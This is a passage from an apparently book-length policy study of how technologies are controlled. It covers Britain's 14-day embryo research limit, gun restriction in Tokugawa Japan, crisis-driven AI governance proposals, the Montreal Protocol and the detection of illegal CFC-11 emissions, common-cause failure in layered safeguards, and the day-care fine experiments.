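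### Embryo research in Britain

Louise Brown, the first person conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in northern England in July 1978. IVF creates embryos outside the body, where scientists could also study them, and British law did not say what scientists could do with them. In 1982 the government appointed a committee of 16 people, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, that included doctors, lawyers and a theologian.

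Members of the Warnock committee could not agree on the moral status of an embryo, and three of them opposed all research on embryos. In 1984 the majority recommended that scientists should need a licence for such research, and that keeping an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation should be a crime. The primitive streak, a line of cells that marks the future axis of the body, appears at about that age. Until then an embryo can still split into twins, so some people argued that it was not yet a distinct individual. The committee could have chosen another biological landmark, such as the beginnings of the nervous system. Warnock later defended the number partly because everyone can count to 14. An inspector can also check a limit set in days from a laboratory's records.

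In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for Enoch Powell's bill to ban embryo research, but its opponents delayed it until it ran out of time. The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists then set up a voluntary licensing body, which gave Britain several years of experience with licensing before it had a law. Scientists, doctors and families affected by inherited diseases campaigned for research. In April 1990, days before the decisive vote, a London team reported the first pregnancies from embryos tested to avoid such diseases.

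Margaret Thatcher's government offered members of parliament a choice between banning embryo research and licensing it, and let them vote by conscience instead of by party. They chose licensing by 364 to 193. Under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, anyone who keeps an embryo after the primitive streak appears or after 14 days, whichever comes first, can go to prison for up to ten years. The Act also created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses and inspects clinics and research projects and gets most of its money from fees. Doctors and embryo researchers may not chair it and must be a minority of its members.

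Verity Harding's book *AI Needs You* (2024) presents this as a model for governing AI and gives much of the credit to Warnock and Thatcher. Chesterman thinks Harding oversells the British law. He also argues that fertility treatment has an unusually clear goal, which makes its limits easier to debate and draw. The change in the Commons between 1985 and 1990 suggests that the campaign and the trial period mattered as much as the two leaders. The settlement gave researchers legal permission and gave their critics outside supervision and a limit backed by criminal law.

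Parliament has since changed the rules around the limit several times. It allowed embryonic stem cell research for a wider range of diseases in 2001, rewrote much of the Act in 2008, and in 2015 permitted a treatment that uses a donor's mitochondria, the structures that power cells. It kept the 14-day limit, but for most of that time the limit did not restrict research, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a dish for much more than a week. That changed in 2016, when teams in Cambridge and New York reported that they had grown embryos for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the rule.

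Many scientists now want to study embryos beyond 14 days. The heart and nervous system begin to form in the third and fourth weeks, and researchers have very little tissue from that period to study miscarriage and birth defects. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research took growing embryos past 14 days off its list of forbidden practices. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a 28-day limit in 2023, and the HFEA proposed the same limit for Britain in November 2024. The HFEA cannot make the change itself because Parliament wrote the 14-day limit into the Act.

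People who believe that an embryo deserves protection from conception oppose any extension. Some supporters of embryo research are also wary, arguing that the public trusted scientists because the limit was firm and would trust them less if it changed as soon as it became inconvenient. Warnock worried that reopening the question would give opponents another chance to ban the research altogether. Those who favour 28 days answer that her committee set a practical limit for the science of its time, and that Parliament kept the power to change it.

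The Act has also begun to fall behind some of the science it was written to govern. Researchers can now grow structures from stem cells that resemble early embryos, without an egg or sperm, and it is unclear whether the Act covers them. British scientists published a voluntary code for this work in 2024, much as their predecessors had done for embryo research in the 1980s.

### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

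Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, during a long civil war. Japanese smiths soon made them in large numbers, and warlords won battles with them. Tokugawa Ieyasu became shogun, the country's military ruler, in 1603, and in 1615 he destroyed his last major rivals. His family ruled until the 1860s.

Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, popularized the story of Japan's retreat from firearms in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). In his account, the shoguns concentrated gunmaking in a few towns, required official permission for each order, and bought so few guns that many smiths turned to other work. The samurai, a warrior class, disliked a weapon that let a farmer kill a trained swordsman, and Japan went back to the sword for more than two centuries. Perrin had nuclear weapons in mind and wanted to show that a society could give up an advanced weapon and still prosper.

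Historians of Japan have corrected much of this. The shoguns never abolished guns. Regional lords kept them in their armouries, schools taught gunnery, and both sides used firearms in the Shimabara rebellion of 1637–38. David Howell's *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) showed that villagers also owned many guns, which they used to drive boar and deer from their crops. Officials registered these guns and limited their use. The use of guns in war did decline, as did efforts to improve them. Most Japanese guns were still matchlocks in the 1850s, long after Western armies had replaced theirs.

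Politics explains the decline of guns in Japan better than the samurai's attachment to swords, which Perrin emphasized. The shogun had a near monopoly on power inside Japan. He limited most lords to one castle, made them spend alternate periods in his capital and kept their families there. A lord who secretly built up an army risked losing his land. Japan also faced no serious foreign attack for two centuries, so its outdated weapons did it no harm.

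This restraint ended after American warships arrived in 1853 to demand that Japan open its ports. The shogunate and the lords began to buy modern rifles and cannon, and in 1868 an alliance of lords used such weapons to help overthrow the shogunate.

### When political control lasts

The table compares what politics supplied in each case.

| | Atomic energy, 1946 | Embryo research in Britain | Firearms in Tokugawa Japan |
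|---|---|---|---|
| Who could decide | Each great power for itself | Parliament | The shogun |
| Competence | Strong among the consultants, weaker among Baruch's advisers | A specialist authority with inspectors | Officials who supervised the gunsmiths |
| Coalition | Brief in the United States, absent between the rivals | Members of several parties, doctors and patients | Rulers with a shared interest in order |
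| What those giving something up received | Promises of later benefits | Legal permission for researchers, a firm limit for critics | Peace, and secure rank for the samurai |
| Leverage | War | Prison or loss of a licence | Loss of land |
| Way to revise the rules | Stages that nobody agreed on | Acts and regulations | The shogun's orders |

Control lasted in Britain and Japan because one authority could compel everyone whose refusal could have defeated it. No such authority existed in 1946, and the plan tried to create one by asking the two strongest states to give up power first. But a national authority can enforce its rules only in its own territory. Parliament's limit applies to a laboratory in Cambridge but not to one in New York, where researchers stopped at 13 days because of professional guidelines.

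Restraint also required little sacrifice in both of the lasting cases. British scientists could not reach their limit for a quarter of a century, and Japan had no enemy with better guns. These cases are therefore poor evidence of whether a control will last once it requires a real sacrifice. Japan's control did not last once it did, and Britain's is only now reaching that point. Britain has an advantage because Parliament can extend the limit to 28 days and still keep licences, inspections and a limit. In 1946 neither government would accept even the first step, so there was no agreement to revise.

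### Does it take a crisis?

Many people who work on AI governance doubt that governments will accept strong international controls until something goes badly wrong. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) make this case in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for Chatham House, a policy institute in London. They argue that lasting international regimes have rarely come from foresight alone. They think competition between the United States and China, along with the power of private companies, makes binding agreement on the most advanced AI close to impossible in normal times. A crisis could briefly change that by making inaction a worse option than cooperation. They do not want a crisis, and they warn that one may produce bad rules or none.

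Their best example is nuclear safety. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had agreed two conventions, one on warning other countries of an accident and one on helping them. The International Atomic Energy Agency already existed and gave them somewhere to negotiate. Chatham House then compares three later crises in more detail:

- **The financial crisis of 2007–08** led to stricter capital rules for banks and a new international body, the Financial Stability Board. All the major economies suffered at once, experts broadly understood how the losses spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and powers to act.
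- **WannaCry**, a piece of ransomware, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in 2017 and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but very little changed internationally, because no institution had the authority to act.
- **COVID-19** killed more than 7 million people by the official count, yet produced little durable international machinery. Governments disputed where the virus came from, blamed one another and competed for vaccines.

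These cases suggest that crises can lead to governance, but that the size of a disaster is a poor guide to what follows. The deadliest of the three led to the least international action. The atomic bombings of 1945 support the same conclusion. Zaidi and Dafoe think the shock of the bomb and the recent war made radical proposals such as international ownership politically respectable. But the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union did not, so the danger gave them different interests. This fits Chatham House's finding that reform is most likely when a crisis harms all the major powers alike.

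The claim that governments rarely act without a crisis is harder to support. Chatham House chose its three cases because the responses differed, and all three began with a crisis, so they cannot show how often governments act without one. Britain legislated on embryos after a medical success, and biologists agreed on precautions at Asilomar before any known accident. But neither control required a powerful state or industry to give up much. The claim may still hold for controls that would, including most of those proposed for advanced AI.

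Chatham House recommends preparing before a crisis by drafting agreements, giving government AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, and defining which events would trigger emergency powers. It also calls for courts and public scrutiny to limit those powers. Investigators would need access to private AI developers' information, since these companies hold most of the evidence about how their systems fail. Without that access, governments could end up arguing over the cause of an AI disaster as they did over the origin of COVID-19.

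Chatham House says that states should settle an agreement's main obligations and broad approach to enforcement in advance, and leave formal commitment until later. This can be difficult. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed on these points, among others, in 1946. Chatham House's example of a draft that was ready in time is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that warm the climate. American officials had prepared a text years earlier, and governments adopted a version of it once enough of them agreed. No sudden disaster prompted the agreement, so the example is better evidence that preparation helps than that states need to wait for a crisis.

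## How the layers strengthen one another: the phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals

The Kigali Amendment extended the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty under which governments ended nearly all production of CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Much of the protocol's success comes from the way its air measurements, production limits, trade rules and payments support one another. Two theories of regulation help explain how.

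### Law that works through other constraints

In *The Law of the Horse*, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig (1999) describes four constraints on what people do. People who break the law risk punishment by the state, and those who break social norms risk punishment by a community. Markets constrain people through prices. Architecture, meaning the physical world and, online, the software, determines what people can do. Law and norms mostly punish people after the act, while a high price or a locked door stops them at the time.

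A government can use law directly or use it to change the other three constraints. Lessig's example is smoking, which a government can ban directly. It can also tax cigarettes to raise their price, pay for advertisements that make smoking less acceptable, or order manufacturers to reduce the nicotine so that cigarettes are less addictive. Each method has advantages and drawbacks, and the best mix depends on which constraints are easiest to change. Norms may be enough in a small, close-knit community but not in a large city.

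Lessig also showed how regulating a product's design can reduce the number of people a government must deal with. To keep pornography from children, he suggested requiring browser makers to offer a children's mode, and websites to block harmful material when that mode was on. At the time, two companies made about 90 percent of browsers, so a rule for those two could have reached almost every family. He worried about how far governments should be allowed to use such indirect methods. His scheme depends on a government that can pass and enforce laws, which international agreements lack.

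### Combining instruments without piling them up

Gunningham and Sinclair (2017) argue in *Smart regulation* that several instruments, enforced by several kinds of organisation, usually work better than one, provided the instruments complement each other. In the United States, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency encouraged companies to cut their toxic emissions by more than the law required. The legal limits still applied to companies that didn't take part, so they could not pollute freely while others paid for improvements.

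Some combinations of instruments are counterproductive, and even compatible ones cost money to run. Gunningham and Sinclair coined the word "smorgasbordism" for the mistake of using every complementary instrument instead of the fewest needed to achieve the result.

They also describe enforcement as a pyramid. Regulators begin at the base with persuasion and move up through warning letters, notices and fines to criminal penalties and the loss of a licence. Most companies should comply near the base, where enforcement is cheap, partly because they know what could follow. Industry bodies, customers, insurers and campaign groups can also do some of the enforcement, and the government steps in when their pressure isn't enough.

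American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. It sets standards for its members and uses education, peer pressure and shaming to make them improve. These methods worked on most operators but not on a few laggards. After five frustrating years, the institute turned to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, which could close a plant. Gunningham and Sinclair call the regulator a "gorilla in the closet" and think that even this unusually successful self-regulation depended on it.

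Gradual escalation is wrong when a breach could cause imminent harm that is irreversible or catastrophic, as when a laboratory is about to release a mirror bacterium. It is also wrong when the regulator has only one chance to influence someone, because escalation needs repeated contact. Gunningham and Sinclair admit that governments claiming to follow their approach often avoid the most coercive measures, at the top of the pyramid, for fear of offending business, and choose whichever instruments are politically convenient.

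### Five ways one layer helps another

These theories, and the cases in earlier chapters, suggest five ways in which one kind of control can make another more effective:

1. **Measurement makes law enforceable.** A reading or a record can prove a breach that the offender denies.
2. **Law makes companies invest in safer designs.** Few companies will develop an expensive alternative while their competitors can keep selling the cheap original. A binding deadline gives all of them a reason to do it.
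3. **A choke point cuts the number of parties to persuade.** A government that can control a few producers need not control millions of users.
4. **Norms lower the cost of enforcement.** People who disapprove of an act mostly avoid it without inspection, and some report those who don't.
5. **Payments and trade rules bring in the reluctant.** They change what a country gains or loses by staying outside.

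All five were at work in the Montreal Protocol, although not equally strongly.

### From spray cans to a treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. CFCs are so stable that they last for decades in the air and can reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more people would develop skin cancer and cataracts.

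Many people knew CFCs as the propellant in hairspray and deodorant. American consumers began to buy fewer aerosols before any government ban, and in 1975 the manufacturer Johnson Wax announced it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. By then many customers and some manufacturers had already given them up, so the ban met less resistance than it would have a few years earlier.

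Public disapproval had much less effect on other uses. People couldn't see the CFCs in a refrigerator or in insulating foam, and they had no obvious alternative to buy. World production fell for some years after 1974 but was growing again by the mid-1980s.

In May 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. They could be sure of the change only because the station had kept records since the 1950s. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while scientists were still arguing about what caused the ozone hole. An expedition was flying instruments through the hole that month, and its results soon implicated chlorine from CFCs. The negotiators had a strong theory that CFCs could destroy ozone and an alarming measurement of ozone loss, but they acted before anyone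 had proved that CFCs caused that loss.

### Few producers, and a reason to find substitutes

A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American company DuPont alone made about a quarter. The protocol took advantage of this by limiting production and what it calls consumption, which has a special meaning:

consumption = production + imports − exports

A government can calculate this figure from the records of a few factories and the customs service, without tracking who owns refrigerators. Production under the treaty excludes feedstocks, which are chemicals used up in making other chemicals.

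The industry at first opposed controls. DuPont had looked for substitutes in the 1970s but largely stopped in the early 1980s, when new regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said substitutes could be ready in about five years if the market would pay for them. The protocol created that market. In March 1988, shortly after a scientific review found that ozone was also declining outside Antarctica, DuPont announced it would stop making CFCs. Electronics companies found they could clean circuit boards with water-based solutions or, in some cases, skip cleaning them. Refrigerator and car manufacturers switched to other refrigerants.

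The substitutes seem to have been partly a result of the law. DuPont expected to sell them, and a ban on the old product would help it, but its research slowed when the threat of regulation receded and resumed when the threat returned. This suggests that the treaty did more than record a change that was coming anyway. Governments also strengthened the effect through the market, as Lessig's scheme would predict. From 1990 the United States taxed CFCs according to how much ozone they could destroy, so the price rose well before the ban.

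### Bringing in poorer countries

Industrialised countries used most of the world's CFCs in 1987, but demand was growing quickly elsewhere. China and India expected hundreds of millions of people to buy their first refrigerators, and neither country joined the Montreal Protocol at the start. Their governments objected that richer countries had caused the damage and now wanted poorer ones to pay more for cooling. If the two countries had stayed out, companies could also have moved CFC production there.

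The protocol used trade bans to discourage countries from staying outside it. Parties had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties from 1990 and stop exporting to them from 1993. A non-party without its own CFC factories would eventually lose its supply, and one with factories would lose most of its foreign customers. The bans did not apply to a non-party that could show it was following the same limits.

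Joining also cost poorer countries fairly little. Those that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year could delay each cut by ten years. In 1990 the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra costs of compliance, such as converting a refrigerator factory. They promised $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The trade ban, the delay and the money were all in place by then, so their separate effects are hard to measure.

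Both the fund and the need for it have since grown. According to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026), richer countries provided a record $965 million for 2024–2026. When the parties met in Kigali in November 2026, they had yet to settle the amount for the next three years. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, estimated that poorer countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion. Rwanda's environment minister, Bernadette Arakwiye, said international commitments also need national licensing systems, quotas and trained technicians. The fund pays for some of this, so richer countries' political decision to contribute supports legal and technical controls in poorer ones.

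### Limits that could tighten

The cuts in the 1987 text would not have saved the ozone layer. They required richer countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. But the treaty also requires the parties to review these limits at least every four years with the help of expert panels, and the parties soon tightened the limits.

| Meeting | CFC limit for richer countries | Other decisions |
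|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Half of the 1986 level from mid-1998 | Freeze on halons, used in fire extinguishers |
| London, 1990 | None from 2000 | Multilateral Fund; poorer countries to end CFCs by 2010 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | None from 1996, apart from a few essential uses | First limits on HCFCs, a weaker substitute that still harms ozone |
| Montreal, 2007 | Already at zero | Earlier end for HCFCs |
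| Kigali, 2016 | Already at zero | Phase-down of HFCs, which warm the climate but don't harm ozone |

The Scientific Assessment Panel reports on the state of the ozone layer every three or four years, and its chairs also tell the parties about new problems, according to *Ozone Assessment Panel Meeting* (2026) from the UN's World Meteorological Organization (WMO). The newest assessment covers the possible effects of injecting particles into the stratosphere, a proposed way to cool the planet, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Another panel advises on technology and costs. Its members have included engineers from companies that used the chemicals, who could tell governments which substitutes worked. This made it harder for a company to claim that a change was impossible when a competitor had already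 made it.

The protocol also has an unusually effective way of turning such advice into law. For chemicals already under control, the parties can tighten the schedule by a two-thirds majority if they can't reach consensus, and the change binds every party without new ratification. They have always reached consensus, but a country that wants to block a decision knows that others could outvote it. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, one powerful government's objection ended six years of negotiations on inspections.

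HFCs, which manufacturers adopted to replace CFCs, show why the parties needed the power to revise the treaty. Adding this new group of chemicals required an amendment, which countries must ratify separately, but the parties already had the panels, the fund and the national ozone offices to carry it out. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing by the treaty's staff, reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

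### What the phase-out achieved

The world consumed about 1.8 million tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals in 1987, weighted by how much ozone each could destroy. By 2005 consumption had fallen to about 83,000 tonnes. UNEP (2022), the UN's environment agency, reported that nearly 99 percent of the banned substances had been phased out, and KT Press gives a figure of 99.5 percent for 2026. The treaty now covers every country in the world.

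The ozone layer recovers much more slowly than production of ozone-destroying chemicals falls, because the chemicals already released stay in the air for decades. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* says that their level in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and has since fallen by about a third, relative to the level before the hole appeared. The 2022 assessment expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Fakti.bg's *The Ozone Hole over Antarctica Reached a Record Size* notes that more recent reports put Antarctic recovery in the 2070s, provided that countries keep to the rules.

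The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) gives its average area at the peak of the season as 25 million square kilometres and attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica. If ozone-destroying chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels, the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) reports that it was also shallower than other large holes on record.

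In *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the treaty's effect on ozone from the effect of the weather. They used climate models to identify the pattern of ozone change, by month and altitude, that falling chlorine levels should produce, and looked for it in satellite records. The observations since 2005 matched that pattern, which is much stronger evidence of recovery than several small ozone holes in a row.

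### The CFC-11 mystery

In 2018 the protocol faced a serious test over CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers had used mainly to make insulating foam. Poorer countries had to stop producing it by 2010, and governments were reporting almost no production. Old foam and equipment would keep leaking the gas for decades, but the leaks should have slowly declined.

Scientists can estimate the world's emissions of such a gas without knowing who releases it. If *B* is the amount in the atmosphere, *E* is the amount emitted each year and *τ* is the average time the gas survives, then

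yearly change in *B* = *E* − *B*/*τ*

CFC-11 lasts about 52 years in the atmosphere on average. In the early 2010s the atmosphere held roughly 5.4 million tonnes of it, so natural processes destroyed a little over 100,000 tonnes a year. The total was falling by only about half that amount, which means people were still emitting around 50,000 tonnes a year.

A team led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA found that the fall in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed after 2012, most likely because yearly emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter. The difference in concentration between the hemispheres had also grown, so the source was probably in the north, and measurements in Hawaii suggested eastern Asia.

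EIA investigators then contacted foam manufacturers in China. Eighteen companies said they used CFC-11, largely because it was cheaper than the legal alternative and made good foam. EIA's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* describes the illegal use as widespread. The investigators could establish from interviews that companies were breaking the law, but not how much of the global rise they had caused.

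That figure comes from *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019). The researchers used frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where CFC-11 levels jumped whenever polluted air passed over. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* reports that these jumps grew after 2012, while data from stations outside Asia showed signs of declining emissions in their regions. The researchers then used weather data to simulate how the polluted air had travelled, according to their account for Dialogue Earth.

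Eastern China emitted an estimated 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with most of the increase coming from Shandong and Hebei provinces. According to Nature Asia, the cause was probably new, unreported production and use rather than faster leakage from old foam. The increase in eastern China accounted for 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. The rest may have come from elsewhere in China or from other countries, but large parts of the world had no monitoring station close enough to detect it.

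In November 2018, the parties asked their scientific and technical panels to investigate. China carried out inspections and closed some illegal plants, and in 2020 a Chinese court jailed the manager of an insulation company for using CFC-11. Other countries didn't stop trading with China or suspend its rights under the treaty. The international response stayed near the base of the enforcement pyramid, with publicity and requests for information, while the Chinese government applied the penalties near the top.

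Emissions from eastern China fell to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, below the 2008–2012 average of about 7,200. Global emissions also dropped sharply. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that exposure and enforcement worked. The plants that Chinese inspectors reported finding were far too small to explain all the extra gas, and nobody has publicly identified who made most of it. Some of the gas is still inside the foam of buildings and refrigerators, and will leak out over the coming decades.

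Measurement was the most important control in this case because the reports governments filed had revealed nothing, but the rise still went undetected for about five years. The measurements led to action because the production was already illegal under both the treaty and Chinese law, so nobody had to negotiate a new rule first. The norm against CFCs did less. It prompted campaigners and scientists to investigate, but it didn't stop foam manufacturers from buying a cheaper chemical that their customers couldn't see.

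### What the treaty still misses

The exemption for feedstocks has become a larger problem than the CFC-11 episode. The negotiators assumed that factories would leak only 0.5 percent of the chemicals they used as feedstocks, and that this use would decline. But *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, 2026) estimates typical emissions at 3.6 percent of production and finds that feedstock use is growing. If nothing changes, this could delay the recovery of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people live, by about seven years. Better measurement can reveal these emissions, but they are legal, so inspectors can't stop them until the parties change the rules.

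A similar gap has appeared with HFC-23, a greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product in some chemical plants. KT Press reports that the emissions countries declare don't match estimates based on atmospheric measurements. WMO warned in September 2026 that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery was disappearing as the global monitoring network shrank, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). With fewer stations, a repeat of the CFC-11 episode could go unnoticed for longer, even though the treaty's rules would stay the same.

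### Why this case was easier than most

CFCs were easier to phase out because they had substitutes and offered no strategic advantage, as Suleyman's nine questions would suggest. The parties could therefore accept limits without the fear that dominated the 1946 talks on atomic energy.

Ozone depletion gave rich and powerful countries their own reasons to act. Light-skinned populations in North America, Europe and Australia faced a higher risk of skin cancer, and the US government calculated that the benefits of a phase-out to Americans would far exceed the cost. Climate change has been much harder to control, partly because fossil fuels are central to the economy and the worst effects often fall on countries with little influence.

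Cheating was also unusually easy to detect. CFCs have no significant natural source, last for decades and spread around the world, so a station hundreds of kilometres away can pick up emissions from a secret factory. Most biological weapons work would leave no comparable trace. Chemical weapons inspectors have to enter a site, and in Syria they waited years to do so.

Finally, no single breach of the protocol could cause a catastrophe. Several years of illegal CFC-11 production damaged the ozone layer, but there was still time to discover the production, embarrass the government responsible and wait for it to act.

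## How combined controls weaken one another or fail together

The links between controls that made the Montreal Protocol effective could also allow a failure in one control to weaken others. For example, enforcement would weaken if the air-monitoring stations closed. A single event can also defeat several controls at once, and a badly designed control can damage another that was working.

### Barriers with holes

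In 1990 the British psychologist James Reason proposed what people now call the Swiss cheese model of accidents, in which each safeguard is a slice of cheese and its weaknesses are the holes. According to *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, the holes open and close at random, and harm occurs when the holes in every slice line up.

*How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations* describes Reason's distinction between two kinds of weakness. Active failures are errors and violations by front-line workers, such as when a reviewer at a DNA company accepts a customer's poor explanation. Latent failures come from management decisions or faulty design, such as a quota that leaves reviewers two minutes for each order. A latent failure can go unnoticed for years and can weaken several layers of defense.

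The Swiss cheese model fits accidents better than attacks. An attacker looks for holes in the controls rather than waiting for them to line up, and can try again after a failure.

### The arithmetic of failing together

Suppose a regime has four controls, and each fails to stop one dangerous attempt in ten. If they are independent, so that the failure of one makes the failure of another no more likely, the chance that all four fail on the same attempt is

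0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each control's failures come from a single cause that defeats all four. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It occurs in 0.1 × 0.1 of attempts, and the chance that all four controls fail becomes roughly

0.1 × 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.1)⁴ ≈ 0.0101

or about one in 100. Each control still fails one time in ten, so a designer who tested them one at a time would not notice the difference.

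If *p* is the chance that all the controls fail on one attempt, the chance of at least one breach in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table applies this to 1,000 attempts.

| Arrangement | Chance that all fail on one attempt | Average number of breaches in 1,000 attempts | Chance of at least one breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent controls | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | about 10% |
| Four controls, a tenth of failures shared | about 1 in 100 | 10 | over 99.9% |
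| Five controls, a tenth of failures shared | about 1 in 100 | 10 | over 99.9% |
| Four controls, a hundredth of failures shared | about 1 in 900 | 1.1 | about 67% |

Adding a fifth control makes almost no difference while the shared cause of failure remains. Removing most of that cause makes the regime about nine times safer with only the original four controls.

These figures are only illustrative. Engineers can estimate failure rates for pumps and valves by counting breakdowns over many years, but nobody has measured a failure rate for a taboo, a licensing office or a parliament. Calculating one would require knowing how many people considered a forbidden act and gave it up, which nobody records.

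### Causes that cross the layers

In 2007, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, set up a bogus company and obtained a licence to buy radioactive material. The licence was an ordinary sheet of paper. They altered the quantity on it and ordered dozens of industrial gauges containing material that could have been used in a dirty bomb. The sellers relied on the licence to check buyers, so one forgery defeated both the regulator's licensing and the sellers' checks.

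A shared cause of failure can be much broader than a forged document. For example, a single government may pay for every control. The American policy on DNA orders relies on federal scientists for testing and on federal grants for compliance, so a hostile president or a budget cut could weaken both the technical and the legal control.

Controls can fail together when nearly everyone who understands a technology works for the companies that make it. Those people will write the safety tests, advise legislators and explain the risks to journalists, so a mistake they share would affect technical standards, law and public opinion. The Montreal Protocol's panels also relied on industry engineers, but competition between their companies made a shared mistake less likely.

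War, or a race between rivals, can weaken technical, legal, cultural and political controls together. In Poland, Finland and the Baltic states, fear of Russia weakened the stigma against anti-personnel mines and ended political support for the treaty that banned them. Anyone who had counted the stigma, the treaty and the political support as independent safeguards would have badly overestimated the protection they gave.

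A shared shock can also strengthen several controls, as Chernobyl did for nuclear safety. The failure of one control can prompt a response through others, which the arithmetic omits. When governments' reports missed the illegal CFC-11, air measurements revealed it and led to inspections. The calculation is therefore too pessimistic for a regime in which controls can reveal one another's failures and there is time to respond.

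### When one control damages another

Maor and Howlett, in *Measuring Policy Instrument Interactions in Policy Mixes*, call two policies counterproductive if together they achieve less than the sum of their separate effects. Cigarette taxes and health campaigns usually reinforce each other, but a very high tax encourages smuggling, which makes cheap cigarettes easier to get and undermines both. In Washington State, taxes based on the weight or volume of cannabis led to much more potent products, which offset campaigns for responsible use. *The State of Policy Instrument Analysis* (Capano and Howlett, 2019) lists predicting such perverse results among the field's unsolved problems.

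A well-known experiment on how a penalty can backfire took place in ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied parents who collected their children after the four o'clock closing time, which forced a teacher to stay late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late pick-ups. They then introduced a fine in six randomly chosen centres, where parents were charged 10 shekels (less than $3) per child for a delay of more than ten minutes, compared with a monthly fee of 1,400 shekels. They removed the fine after week 16 and kept counting for four more weeks.

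| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine in weeks 5–16 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without a fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Parents' lateness doubled under the fine and did not fall when the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and say their data can't rule out either. Parents who had feared something vaguer, such as losing their place, may have learned from the fine that the worst penalty was small. Or they may have begun to see the teacher's extra time as a service they could buy rather than a favour they shouldn't abuse. In that case the fine destroyed a cultural control, and removing the fine did not restore it.

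*Revenge of the Game Theorist* quotes the Israeli economist Ariel Rubinstein, who was sceptical of the study and thought that behavioural economists accept "sexy" results too readily. Nick Brown, who checks published research for errors, also finds it hard to believe that the study took place exactly as described. The blog post *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024) quotes his objection that the number of children in each centre never seems to change. A reader replied that the paper gives only one enrolment figure per centre. Brown also says that Rubinstein asked to contact the centres and that the researchers had lost the list of names. These objections are reasons for caution, but they are not evidence that the data are false.

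*The Second Day-Care Center Study*, a short draft by Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), reported the same result from a repeat of the experiment. The managers agreed to take Rubinstein's calls about the repeat. Lateness rose most among families who had often been late before the fine. In an online survey experiment that readers of the blog post discussed, people said a fine would make them more punctual, but people may not accurately predict their own behavior.

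A fine in a French town had the opposite effect. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, studied 32 children's centres in Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, which began fining late parents in January 2013. Late pick-ups fell from an average of 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had involved parents in designing the fine and justified it by the trouble lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. The town introduced all these features together, and the study had no comparison group, so it is unclear which of them mattered.

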